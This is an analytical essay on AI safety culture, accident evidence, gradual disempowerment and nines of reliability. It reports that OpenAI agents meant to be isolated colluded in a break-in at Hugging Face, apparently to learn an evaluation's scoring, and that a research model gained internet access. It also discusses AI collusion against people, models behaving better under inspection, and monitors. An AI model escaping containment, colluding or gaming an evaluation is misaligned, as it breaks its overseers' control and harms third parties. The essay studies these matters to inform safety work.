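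Even lesser accidents at AI companies would probably be too rare to study this way. To detect the difference between 10% and 12% in the staffing example, a researcher would need about 3,800 companies of each kind, assuming the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. At most a few dozen companies train leading models.

Hendrycks and Woodside apply factors from other industries to AI, which assumes that those factors mattered there. The evidence for that is mostly case histories. Their approach also assumes that AI accidents will happen in similar ways. That seems reasonable for deadlines and staffing, because an AI company is an organization of people like any other. It is more doubtful for inspection, because an AI model, unlike a corroded pipe, might behave better while it is being inspected. Finally, the approach assumes that measures against common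 accidents also work against the worst ones. But at some agencies, rewarding work groups for having few accidents made serious accidents more common.

People can also easily attribute an accident afterwards to a factor they already favor. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* cites the Uber crash in Tempe as an example of competitive pressure. In its account, engineers disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious beside competitors' vehicles, and a passenger died. The victim was a pedestrian, and the reasons investigators reported for disabling the brake concerned radar interference and false alarms, not competitors. Competition may have played some part, but the crash is much weaker evidence of competitive pressure than this account suggests.

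Hendrycks and Woodside themselves warned that research with an indirect justification can drift from its purpose. This is most likely when the researchers never cared about existential risk or gradually come to care more about a substitute goal. They wanted researchers and funders who did care about existential risk to keep checking that the work was still relevant. In practice, this would mean a small group asking a much larger one a version of the question that Hendrycks and Woodside had complained about.

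A further difficulty is that researchers can claim an indirect benefit for almost any work. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire, called an X-Risk Sheet, on which researchers explain how a paper bears on existential risk. It has separate questions about direct and "diffuse" effects, and they filled in examples for existing papers. One paper was about detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a neural network. They listed a better safety culture among its indirect benefits, because it introduced new ideas that others could build on. They listed the same benefit for a mathematical proof that ideal agents tend to seek power in a wide range of situations.

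The sheets also weaken the complaint about the direct question, because both papers' sheets include an answer to that question too. The trojan paper was supposed to help against AI systems that turn on their operators without warning, and the proof against power-seeking. The direct question therefore seems to exclude very few technical papers, but it is a bigger obstacle for courses, conferences and regulation.

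Indirect effects can also be harmful. The sheets include a question about how a paper could make things worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that reliable trojan detection might lead armies to trust AI weapons, and that software for spotting unusual behavior might help a totalitarian regime stay in power. They judged that the benefits outweighed these risks, but measured neither.

Testing each factor against events that happen often would give better evidence. An experimenter could show reviewers a stream of warnings about a model, vary the share of false alarms, and count how many real problems they miss. A company could check whether teams skip more tests as a launch approaches. Researchers could also use staffing and deadlines to predict which companies will have the most near misses, and publish the prediction beforehand. Tests like these could show that a factor makes no difference,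 which case histories seldom do. Estimating the risk of catastrophe from events such as missed warnings would still require guesswork, but less than before.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

The X-Risk Sheets include a question about "sudden, large-scale loss of life", but Hendrycks and Mazeika also listed slower dangers, such as enfeeblement, in which people hand so much over to machines that they can no longer govern themselves. In *Engineering a safer world risk modelling and safety*, a former risk modeler at the UK government's AI Security Institute argues that even an acute disaster, including human extinction, would follow a long buildup of failures. Others have argued that the buildup itself could be most or all of the catastrophe.

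Kasirzadeh, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts "decisive" existential risks, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake news and videos have destroyed public trust, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

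One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The pandemic showed how quickly a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that the complexity makes her account more realistic. She recommends simulations and monitoring for critical thresholds. This is a sensible research plan, but she doesn't say where the thresholds would be.

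Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen gradually, without a sudden final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army. In the US, pay for labor equals about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. If AI could do nearly all the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people need. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might come to resemble some oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes.

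Problems in one of the three systems could also worsen problems in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the government instead taxed AI and gave everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without any AI seeking power, if people and institutions simply follow their own incentives.

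In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a skeptic replies that the convincing versions of this story either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people with enormous power. Humans would still own the capital, and could live on its income or tax the AI systems. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and honest AI advisers could warn them. A slow problem would also give people time to understand it and respond. The skeptic guesses that if alignment is solved, the chance that everyone is still disempowered is ten times lower than the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. However, the skeptic takes seriously a middle case, in which AI systems do not seek power but represent their users' interests imperfectly.

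One of the paper's authors answered that ownership depends on a government to enforce it, and that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority, for instance, still collects money in the king's name, although he has little say in how it is spent. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. This history partly supports the skeptic, because the kings noticed they were losing power and fought back, though they still lost it.

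In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for including only feedback that increases the risk. He argues that real societies would organize, protest and change course. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, just as a rumor can start a run on a sound bank. His description of the two papers is somewhat unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolutions, and argue that AI would weaken them. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account the government responds by expanding it.

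Jedlička is right that the strength of the resistance matters, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each disruption leads on average to *r* further disruptions of the same size. If *r* is less than 1, the total that follows from a single disruption, counting the first, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

The total is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the disruptions never die out. Protest, regulation and repair lower *r*. Neither paper estimates *r* or anything similar, and a diagram of reinforcing loops looks the same whether the harm fades or grows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as nonlinear, but its example runs in one direction, from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and then to people who cannot afford to live.

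A gradual catastrophe would produce data before the end, which a sudden one might not. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Two of them also worked with researchers at Anthropic on an early attempt to measure something related. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude for signs that the model might give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing all their messages to a romantic partner.

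Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and the mix of people who left ratings may have changed. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases better than average. This could create a feedback loop, because companies use such ratings to train later models.

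The study covers individuals in single conversations, and someone who lets a chatbot write their love letters has not lost influence over the economy or the government. To connect these individual effects to society, Sharma and colleagues predict that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If the AI distorts the judgment of the people on these teams, more and more of the work that shapes the economy and culture could stop reflecting what people value.

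## Safety culture and its evidence

Nuclear experts coined the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Hendrycks and Woodside ranked safety culture above every other contributing factor. The ranking is plausible, because culture affects whether people use the other safeguards. A company can write a rule for delaying a launch, but an engineer who finds a problem the night before may keep quiet if the last person who delayed a launch lost a promotion.

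In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside thought machine learning had a poor safety culture. They believed that many researchers dismissed talk of safety or alignment, and that people who began with existential risks from superintelligence usually suffered socially or damaged their cause.

### Leveson's ranking

Hendrycks and Woodside based the ranking on a quotation from Leveson, who had called safety culture the most important thing "to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". Hendrycks and Mazeika trace the quotation to a 2020 workshop presentation introducing STAMP, the accident model behind Leveson's view of safety as a control problem. The quotation is the judgment of an engineer with decades of experience, not the result of a study that compared culture with other factors.

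In other talks, Leveson gave culture a smaller role. *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (Leveson 2019) lists it as one of several social controls, alongside regulation, insurance, the courts and self-interest. *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* names it as one of four systemic factors for accident investigators to consider. The others are the safety information system, communication among controllers, and changes over time.

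Her book *Engineering a Safer World* instead names top management's concern about safety as the most important factor separating safe companies from otherwise similar unsafe ones. The two rankings are compatible if managers create the culture, and Leveson thinks they do. In *Designing an Effective SMS*, a tutorial on safety management systems, Leveson (2025) tells managers that they establish the culture through the goals they set and the behavior they reward.

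Leveson divides culture into three levels, following the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein. The top level consists of everyday products such as hazard analyses, the middle level of the organization's stated rules and policies, and the bottom level of assumptions that people seldom state, such as a belief that safety and productivity conflict. She warns that changing only the top two levels has little lasting effect, and that trying to change a culture without changing its environment is "doomed to failure".

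This advice is mainly for companies and government agencies, which have someone in charge. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to change a research field, which has no chief executive who can set its goals or promote the people who take safety seriously.

### Five habits and just culture

Hendrycks and Woodside listed five habits that can improve a safety culture. The list comes from research on high-reliability organizations, in particular a 1999 paper by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

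| Habit | In a dangerous industry | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | A sailor on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck. Officers sent the planes in the air to land bases until someone found it, and commended him the next day | Staff investigate why a monitor missed a bad action, although the action did no harm |
| Reluctance to simplify | Investigators do not stop at "pilot error" | Engineers do not stop at "the model got confused" |
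| Sensitivity to operations | Controllers watch where the planes are as well as where the schedule puts them | Someone regularly reads what the agents are doing instead of looking only at their scores |
| Commitment to resilience | Crews practice recovering from surprises | The company rehearses withdrawing a model and going back to an older one |
| Loosely specified structures | In an emergency, the person who knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank | A junior engineer can take a worry straight to the person who can stop a training run |

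Weick and Sutcliffe later replaced the fifth habit with "deference to expertise". Hendrycks and Woodside took the original habit to be mostly about information, which should be able to reach the whole organization without going through fixed reporting chains.

Leveson, who thinks high-reliability theory confuses reliability with safety, considers this kind of advice useless. Her example is a policy that asks employees to "be mindful of weak signals", because nobody can define either mindfulness or a weak signal. She would tell employees to immediately report anything they think is unsafe, and train them to recognize the hazards in their work.

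Loose structures can also leave nobody responsible. The managers of the early US ballistic missile program thought safety was so important that they made it everyone's job. Many incidents followed, especially where subsystems met, and the managers learned that someone had to be in charge of safety. This does not rule out the fifth habit as Hendrycks and Woodside described it, because a company can let people share warnings freely and still name the person who must act on them.

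People also have to feel safe giving the warning. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, wrote a book about this called *Just Culture*. In a just culture, employees can report honest mistakes without being punished, because the organization gains more from learning about a mistake than from penalizing whoever made it. Pruchnicki (2024), who testified to a Senate committee about Boeing, said such an organization thinks "we had an error" and does not ask who made it.

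Fear of punishment can contribute to accidents. In Leveson's account of the 2005 derailment on Japan's Fukuchiyama line, the train driver was distracted by trying to make sure that nobody would report him for a minor infraction. He did not slow down for a curve, and he and 106 passengers died. In US aviation, by contrast, the Aviation Safety Reporting System protects pilots from punishment when they report their own mistakes.

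Dekker and Leveson accept punishment for gross negligence and disregard for other people's safety. They also hold more people accountable than usual, including managers who created the pressure behind a mistake and designers who made it easy to make. The difficult cases involve people who deliberately break a rule for what they believe is a good safety reason. A company must sometimes punish them to protect its secrets, but if it always does, it may not hear about its worst problems.

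### Changing a research field

Hendrycks and Woodside thought safety could become a norm in machine learning only after researchers accepted that the risks were real and had safety problems they could work on without endangering their careers. They therefore wanted clearly defined tasks with metrics for progress, and then grants, workshops and prizes for people who worked on them. They expected norms to follow once safety research had become ordinary work.

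Benchmarks, standard tests for comparing methods, were central to this plan. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that a good benchmark makes a vague goal concrete and can attract a large community. Their example was anomaly detection, which researchers had begun to study in deep learning several years earlier. By 2022 it had measurable goals and fairly mature methods, and the two hoped it might one day be simple and reliable enough for regulators to require.

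Hendrycks and Woodside also thought some technical problems were better for safety culture than others. Making a system highly reliable, unlike improving its average accuracy, requires researchers to think about rare disasters. They considered teaching human values to AI important too, but less useful for forming this habit. They supported public outreach as well, provided it was not so extreme that it turned researchers against safety.

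The plan fits what they knew about machine learning, where a popular benchmark can shape what thousands of people work on. In Schein's terms, however, benchmarks and workshops belong to the upper levels of culture, and the plan works only if they gradually change the assumptions underneath. That may happen with students who spend years on safety problems, but it is less likely with researchers who enter a competition for the prize.

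Even a safety-minded research field would not control the executives who decide when to launch a model. But graduates who care about safety may eventually become executives, or refuse to work for careless ones. Hendrycks and Woodside were relying on slow effects like these.

### What studies of injuries found

Most of the statistical evidence concerns safety climate, meaning employees' shared perceptions of how their organization treats safety. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire on matters such as whether managers act on safety complaints. The idea goes back to the psychologist Dov Zohar, who in 1980 defined it as workers' "unified set of cognitions" about safety in their organization (quoted in Griffin and Curcuruto, *Safety Climate*). Climate is easier to measure than culture, and many researchers treat it as the visible part of culture.

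In the 2009 meta-analysis *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley and colleagues found that safe behavior was most strongly related to individual employees' knowledge and motivation. Accidents and injuries were most strongly related to the group's safety climate. Groups with better climates tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about −0.39 after correction for measurement error (0 would mean no linear relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one).

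If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.39 would mean that about 63% of workgroups with a worse-than-average climate had more injuries than average, compared with 37% of groups with a better-than-average climate. That difference would be useful to an insurer or a factory inspector, though many groups with a good climate would still have a bad record.

The direction of cause and effect is less clear. An employee who has seen a colleague get hurt may well give management a worse score on the next questionnaire. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated the effect of climate on injuries from the effect of injuries on climate. It found that injuries predicted an organization's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. Some questionnaires had also included items that did not belong in a measure of climate, which made the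 relationship look stronger than it was. Employees' belief in management's commitment to safety was the aspect of climate that predicted injuries most reliably, which supports what Leveson writes about managers.

Underreporting probably biases the results in the other direction. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that US employees may leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. If employees hide more injuries where the climate is bad, official records will make those workplaces look safer than they are, and the true relationship could be stronger than the measured one.

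In *How is safety climate formed* (2019), Yimin He and colleagues combined 136 later studies to examine what produces a good safety climate. It was most strongly related to interactions between people at work, followed by the organization's general climate and its leadership. These are also correlations, but they suggest that a company should pay attention to how supervisors and colleagues respond to worries day to day, and not rely on a statement from the chief executive.

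These studies are much better evidence than case histories, because they include workplaces where nothing went wrong. But they measured workplace injuries, most of which are things like falls, cuts and strained backs, and these are the wrong kind of accident for an argument about AI catastrophes. Leveson served on the commission that examined BP after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. Control's *Lessons from Texas City* (2007) reports her view that injury rates are a misleading measure of process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and large leaks. BP had treated its falling injury rate as a sign that the refinery was under control. Executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig on the day it exploded in 2010, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury.

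This evidence applies even less to AI companies. Their employees are not the people most likely to be hurt by their models, so they have less personal reason than miners to notice danger. A questionnaire could still show whether employees feel able to report problems, but no one has shown that good answers predict fewer serious AI incidents.

### Disputes about the concept

James Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model of accidents, supported the idea of safety culture, but he wrote that attempts to describe an organization's culture must seem to engineers to have "the definitional precision of a cloud" (Reason, 1997). The National Academies describe safety culture more clearly as the priority an organization gives to safety, although a company's stated priority may differ from its real one.

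Frank Guldenmund, a safety researcher at Delft, reviewed the field in *The nature of safety culture* (2000) and found many definitions and questionnaires but few models of how culture affects safety. He also doubted that a questionnaire could reach the deepest of Schein's levels, since people cannot easily report assumptions they have never noticed. Studying these assumptions takes interviews and long observation, which are expensive and produce results that are hard to compare between companies.

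In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey argued that people who explain accidents by safety culture tend to reduce it to the attitudes of individuals, often those with the least authority, and neglect power and conflicts of interest. She also doubted that managers could engineer a culture to prevent accidents. Leveson's approach avoids part of this criticism, because she holds senior managers responsible and wants to change incentives and structures as well as attitudes. The 2022 argument is more exposed to it, because Hendrycks and Woodside listed incentives and competition separately and measured the field's safety culture mainly by what researchers thought about safety.

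Investigators can also reason in a circle by inferring a bad culture from an accident and then using that culture to explain the accident. The University of Bristol's *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents* examined the published investigations of twelve major events and sorted the recurring factors into ten themes, including leadership, operational attitudes and commercial pressure. The themes are useful as a checklist for companies, but case histories like these do not show how much each factor matters.

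In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of US nuclear weapons accidents, Scott Sagan found a series of near misses in the US military's records, even though the military took nuclear safety very seriously and had the discipline, training and sense of purpose that high-reliability researchers admired. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were on their way when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

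Sagan argued that a strong culture can make such problems worse. Members of a close and disciplined organization may hide mistakes from outsiders, and sometimes from their own superiors, out of loyalty or to protect their careers. The organization then learns too little from its near misses. His evidence is also a collection of cases, and no accidental nuclear explosion occurred. But he shows that shared values and strong commitment are not enough for safety, because people can also be committed to their organization's reputation. A company whose staff believe the world needs it to win the AI race may have the same problem.

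### Careful companies and careless rivals

A reader of the 2022 post asked how anyone could establish a safety culture while Google was competing with Facebook and the United States with China. A careless company can use the money and time that a careful rival spends on safety to make its own model more capable. The reader also asked who would enforce good behavior.

This could matter even if culture works exactly as Leveson hopes. Suppose a careful company's models cause one serious incident a year for every million users, and a careless company's models cause five. If each company has half the market, the average is three. If the careful company loses customers because of the delays until it has only a tenth of the market, the average rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6. The careful company is as safe as before, but the public is less safe because most people now use the careless company's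 models.

Leveson would dispute the assumption that a company has to lose customers by being careful. She describes a proposed US rule against factory presses that required workers to put their hands under the ram. Manufacturers protested that it would reduce production, and regulators dropped it. One manufacturer later made the change for humanitarian reasons, and its production rose by 5 to 15%. The National Academies mention the aluminum company Alcoa, which became very safe and very profitable under Paul O'Neill, its chief executive in the 1990s.

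These cases are encouraging, but a company that injures its own workers pays for much of the harm through lost production, compensation and damaged equipment. An AI company might pay very little of the cost of a catastrophe, and the rest would fall on everyone else. The business case for safety is therefore probably weaker in AI, unless courts or regulators make companies pay more of that cost.

Hendrycks later gave another answer to the objection, pointing out that disasters also happen without competition. The space race had mostly ended when the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and Chernobyl was a state project with no commercial rivals. He is right that removing competitors would not make AI safe. But even without a rival, NASA was under pressure to keep up an ambitious launch schedule.

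The better reply is that culture needs support from rules and outside inspection. This fits Leveson's advice against changing a culture without changing its environment, and the 2022 list of contributing factors, which includes regulation. If a rule makes every company test for three months, none can gain an advantage by testing for only two weeks. The rule cannot make testers curious, however, so culture still affects the quality of the tests.

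The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut is a good example of the two working together. In 1996, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that the plant's managers did not tolerate dissent and that employees were discouraged from asking questions. The regulator kept the reactors shut and required the owner to bring in outside overseers to check how managers treated employees who raised safety concerns. The owner had a strong reason to change because it could not sell the plant's power until the regulator was satisfied. Two of the three reactors eventually reopened.

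After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture by outside experts. They found that senior managers and other employees had very different ideas of that culture, and they made 53 recommendations, which three of the experts discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2024. But the review finished more than five years after the first crash, and only weeks after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Outside reviewers can detect a bad safety culture, but they are of limited use if they start only after a disaster.

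International competition is a harder problem, because a regulator in Washington cannot inspect a laboratory in Beijing. Rules in one country could still protect people from its own companies, but they would do less about a race between governments, whose officials might want the companies to hurry.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Several events in the second half of 2026 gave outsiders an unusual view of how leading AI companies treat safety. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the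 evaluation was scored.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company preoccupied with failure should want an independent investigation with published results. The break-in is poor evidence about culture, because it could have happened at a company where employees were afraid to speak up or at one where everyone spoke freely and still missed the problem. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know who had noticed early signs and what happened when they reported them.

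In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases and a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

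The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the competition objection, because a leading company stopped important work while its rivals could continue. But they came after incidents, and they were too short to show that OpenAI would accept a six-month delay. A defender of OpenAI's culture can point out that managers put safety ahead of the schedule. A critic can reply that a company determined to learn from the July break-in should not have let another model reach the internet by September. But OpenAI may have found the second problem because it had started looking harder.

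The value of the new safety cases will depend on how OpenAI uses them. Leveson lists heavy reliance on safety cases as one sign of a "culture of compliance", in which people write long arguments after finishing the design and change little in the product. She advises assessors to look for evidence that a system is unsafe. If OpenAI's reviewers sometimes send a model back, that would be better evidence of a working safety culture than long documents.

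The most direct test of just culture came in October, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

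Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, and researchers can break a rule while doing useful safety work. By Dekker's standard, it would matter whether the rule was clear, whether OpenAI treated others who broke it the same way, and whether the researchers had a workable way to raise their concerns. Outsiders cannot settle these questions from the two sides' statements.

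Other employees will probably talk to outside evaluators less if they believe it could get them fired, even if OpenAI had a fair reason for the dismissals. They might instead conclude that only a specific kind of disclosure is forbidden, and then a clearer rule could help. OpenAI could find out which by comparing the number of internal safety reports before and after October, although a drop could also mean that there were fewer problems.

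Both companies gave outsiders more access that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, about its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

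According to Leveson, such oversight can fail when overseers get so close to a project that they lose their objectivity, or stay so far away that they no longer understand it. Overseers who work inside a company can keep their understanding more easily than their objectivity. They also lack the authority of the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison, whose agency can penalize a bank. METR can publish a damaging report, which may be a strong deterrent for a company that depends on public trust, but it cannot keep a model off the market as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept Millstone's reactors shut.

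Embedded evaluators could still collect evidence about culture that isolated incidents do not provide. They could give employees at both companies the same confidential questionnaire every year and publish the results, so that readers could compare the companies before the next accident. Transocean, which owned Deepwater Horizon, had the results of a similar survey before the rig exploded. One worker had written that he was "petrified" of dropping anything from a height because he was afraid of being fired, even though the area below was closed off and nobody could be hurt. Investigators also learned that many of the crew had been entering false data into the company's safety tracking system.

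## Reducing risk in steps or solving it once

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to keep lowering the probability of a catastrophe. They did not expect a better safety culture, or any other measure, to make AI completely safe, but they thought that going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe would be highly valuable. Other researchers think such progress may be worth little if the first serious failure kills everyone. Part of this disagreement is about arithmetic.

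### The risk equation and the four research areas

Hendrycks and Mazeika's formula, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, covers one hazard at a time. To get the total risk, an analyst weights each hazard by its probability and adds the results. Hendrycks and Mazeika matched the formula's terms to the four research areas from the 2021 paper. The examples below use an imaginary AI agent that pays a company's bills.

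| Research area | What it lowers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Hazard: how common and how severe the model's own dangerous tendencies are | The agent does not invent payments to meet a target |
| Monitoring | Exposure | A detector flags an odd payment, and a clerk holds it back |
| Robustness | Vulnerability | A forged bill with hidden instructions does not fool the agent |
| Systemic safety | All three | The company's bank gets better at stopping fraud, whichever agents its customers use |

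Hendrycks and Mazeika called the equation "notional" and did not intend it for calculations such as halving all three terms to cut the risk to an eighth. Nobody has a unit for exposure to a deceptive AI. The equation works better as a checklist. A team might use it to notice that they have improved the agent's behavior but have not decided who will stop a bad payment.

The terms can also work against one another. A robust model is harder for attackers to disrupt, but if the model has bad goals, it may also be harder for its operators to disrupt. Monitoring lowers exposure only if somebody acts on the warnings.

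The longer version, which includes people's ability to cope, cannot rank existential risks because it makes them all infinite. Comparing them requires actual probabilities.

### Nines of reliability

If *p* is the probability of success, the number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*).

A 90% chance of success is one nine, 95% is 1.3 nines, and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely.

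Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that each extra nine would also make civilization last ten times longer on average, so the returns do not diminish steeply. They acknowledged that they were making a simplistic assumption, a Poisson process, in which a catastrophe is equally likely at every moment no matter how long people have already survived. Under that assumption they are right, because if the yearly risk is *q*, the average wait for the catastrophe is about 1/*q* years. The chance of surviving a century is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰.

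| Yearly risk | Nines per year | Average survival | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1,000 years | 90% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 10,000 years | 99% |

The returns in the last column do diminish. The third nine raises the chance of surviving the century by more than 50 percentage points, and the fourth by only about 9. Someone who mainly cares about people alive in the next hundred years should therefore value the fourth nine much less than the third, but someone who gives equal weight to every year of civilization should value the fourth more.

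Returns can also diminish even for the second person if the rate isn't constant. For example, most of the danger may come in a short period. Suppose AI could destroy civilization only during one decade, and that a civilization that gets through it lasts equally long in every case. Raising the chance of getting through from 90% to 99% adds a nine but makes the average future only 10% longer. The next nine, from 99% to 99.9%, adds less than 1%.

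The benefit of making AI safer also depends on other dangers. If AI carries a yearly risk of 1% and everything else together carries 0.1%, civilization lasts 91 years on average. Adding a nine to AI's safety, which cuts its risk tenfold, raises this to 500 years, and a second nine raises it to 909. Further reductions in AI risk can't raise it above 1,000 years, so at that point people should work on the other dangers.

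The yearly risk also depends on how often people take risks. If companies release ten times as many dangerous systems a year, each system needs an extra nine of safety to keep the total risk the same.

Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley, said in December 2025 that companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. A factor of a million is six nines. Twenty improvements would be enough if each halved the remaining risk, so the size of the goal does not by itself rule out working in steps.

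### Unlimited optimizers

Some theorists begin with an AI of unlimited ability and ask what could make it safe. Hendrycks and Woodside called this asymptotic reasoning, because it concerns what happens as some quantity grows without limit. They thought it a useful exercise but a poor basis for a whole field. It rules out any safeguard that a perfect adversary could defeat and gives researchers very little to test.

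The theorists often appeal to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart originally stated it about statistical patterns, which tend to break down once people use them for control. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the scores become a worse measure of what the pupils know. A powerful AI might likewise maximize whatever measure people gave it and ruin what they wanted. Hendrycks and Woodside replied that if this always happened, nobody could ever give an AI a safe goal, but that Goodhart's law does not imply that it always happens. They concluded that people must keep improving the measures, and that other systems must counteract an AI that exploits them.

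A company that maximizes profit does not usually have its competitors murdered, because the state would punish it. Russell had argued that clever systems always find loopholes, as multinational companies do in tax law. Hendrycks and Woodside answered that tax law consists mostly of precise rules, whereas a criminal court can apply vaguer standards, such as whether someone acted reasonably. Neural networks can handle vague standards too, so some AI systems could act as watchdogs or lie detectors for others. Attackers and watchdogs will both improve, and safety depends on the gap between their abilities.

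The state and the court in these examples are at least as powerful as those they restrain. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted this limit. They did not think anyone could restrain a system far more intelligent than all others, so they wanted to prevent any one system from gaining such a lead. Research on watchdogs alone cannot guarantee that no system will.

They also recognized that AI systems might cooperate against people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the field's best-known pessimists, thinks twenty superintelligences with different goals would make agreements with one another and leave humanity out, because people could not check the superintelligences' promises. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives this worry some support, since OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents cooperated in it. But those agents all belonged to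 one company, so they are weaker evidence about systems with different makers and goals.

Another part of the case against asymptotic reasoning comes from military and computer security, where defenders who cannot make attacks impossible often try to make them harder. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that removing a weakness makes an attack harder, so fewer adversaries try, the ones who do achieve less, and some may decide to behave better. They hoped this would eventually work on powerful AI systems as well as on people. It might, but attacks get easier as the attacker becomes more capable, so defenders would have to keep making them harder.

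The theorists are right that the number of nines means little unless the tester also specifies who or what chooses the inputs. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. About 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs are possible, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. Someone who typed in random inputs would not find a bad one before the end of the universe. The program therefore has about 2,300 nines of reliability, but an attacker who understands it may still be able to find a bad input.

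### Starting early

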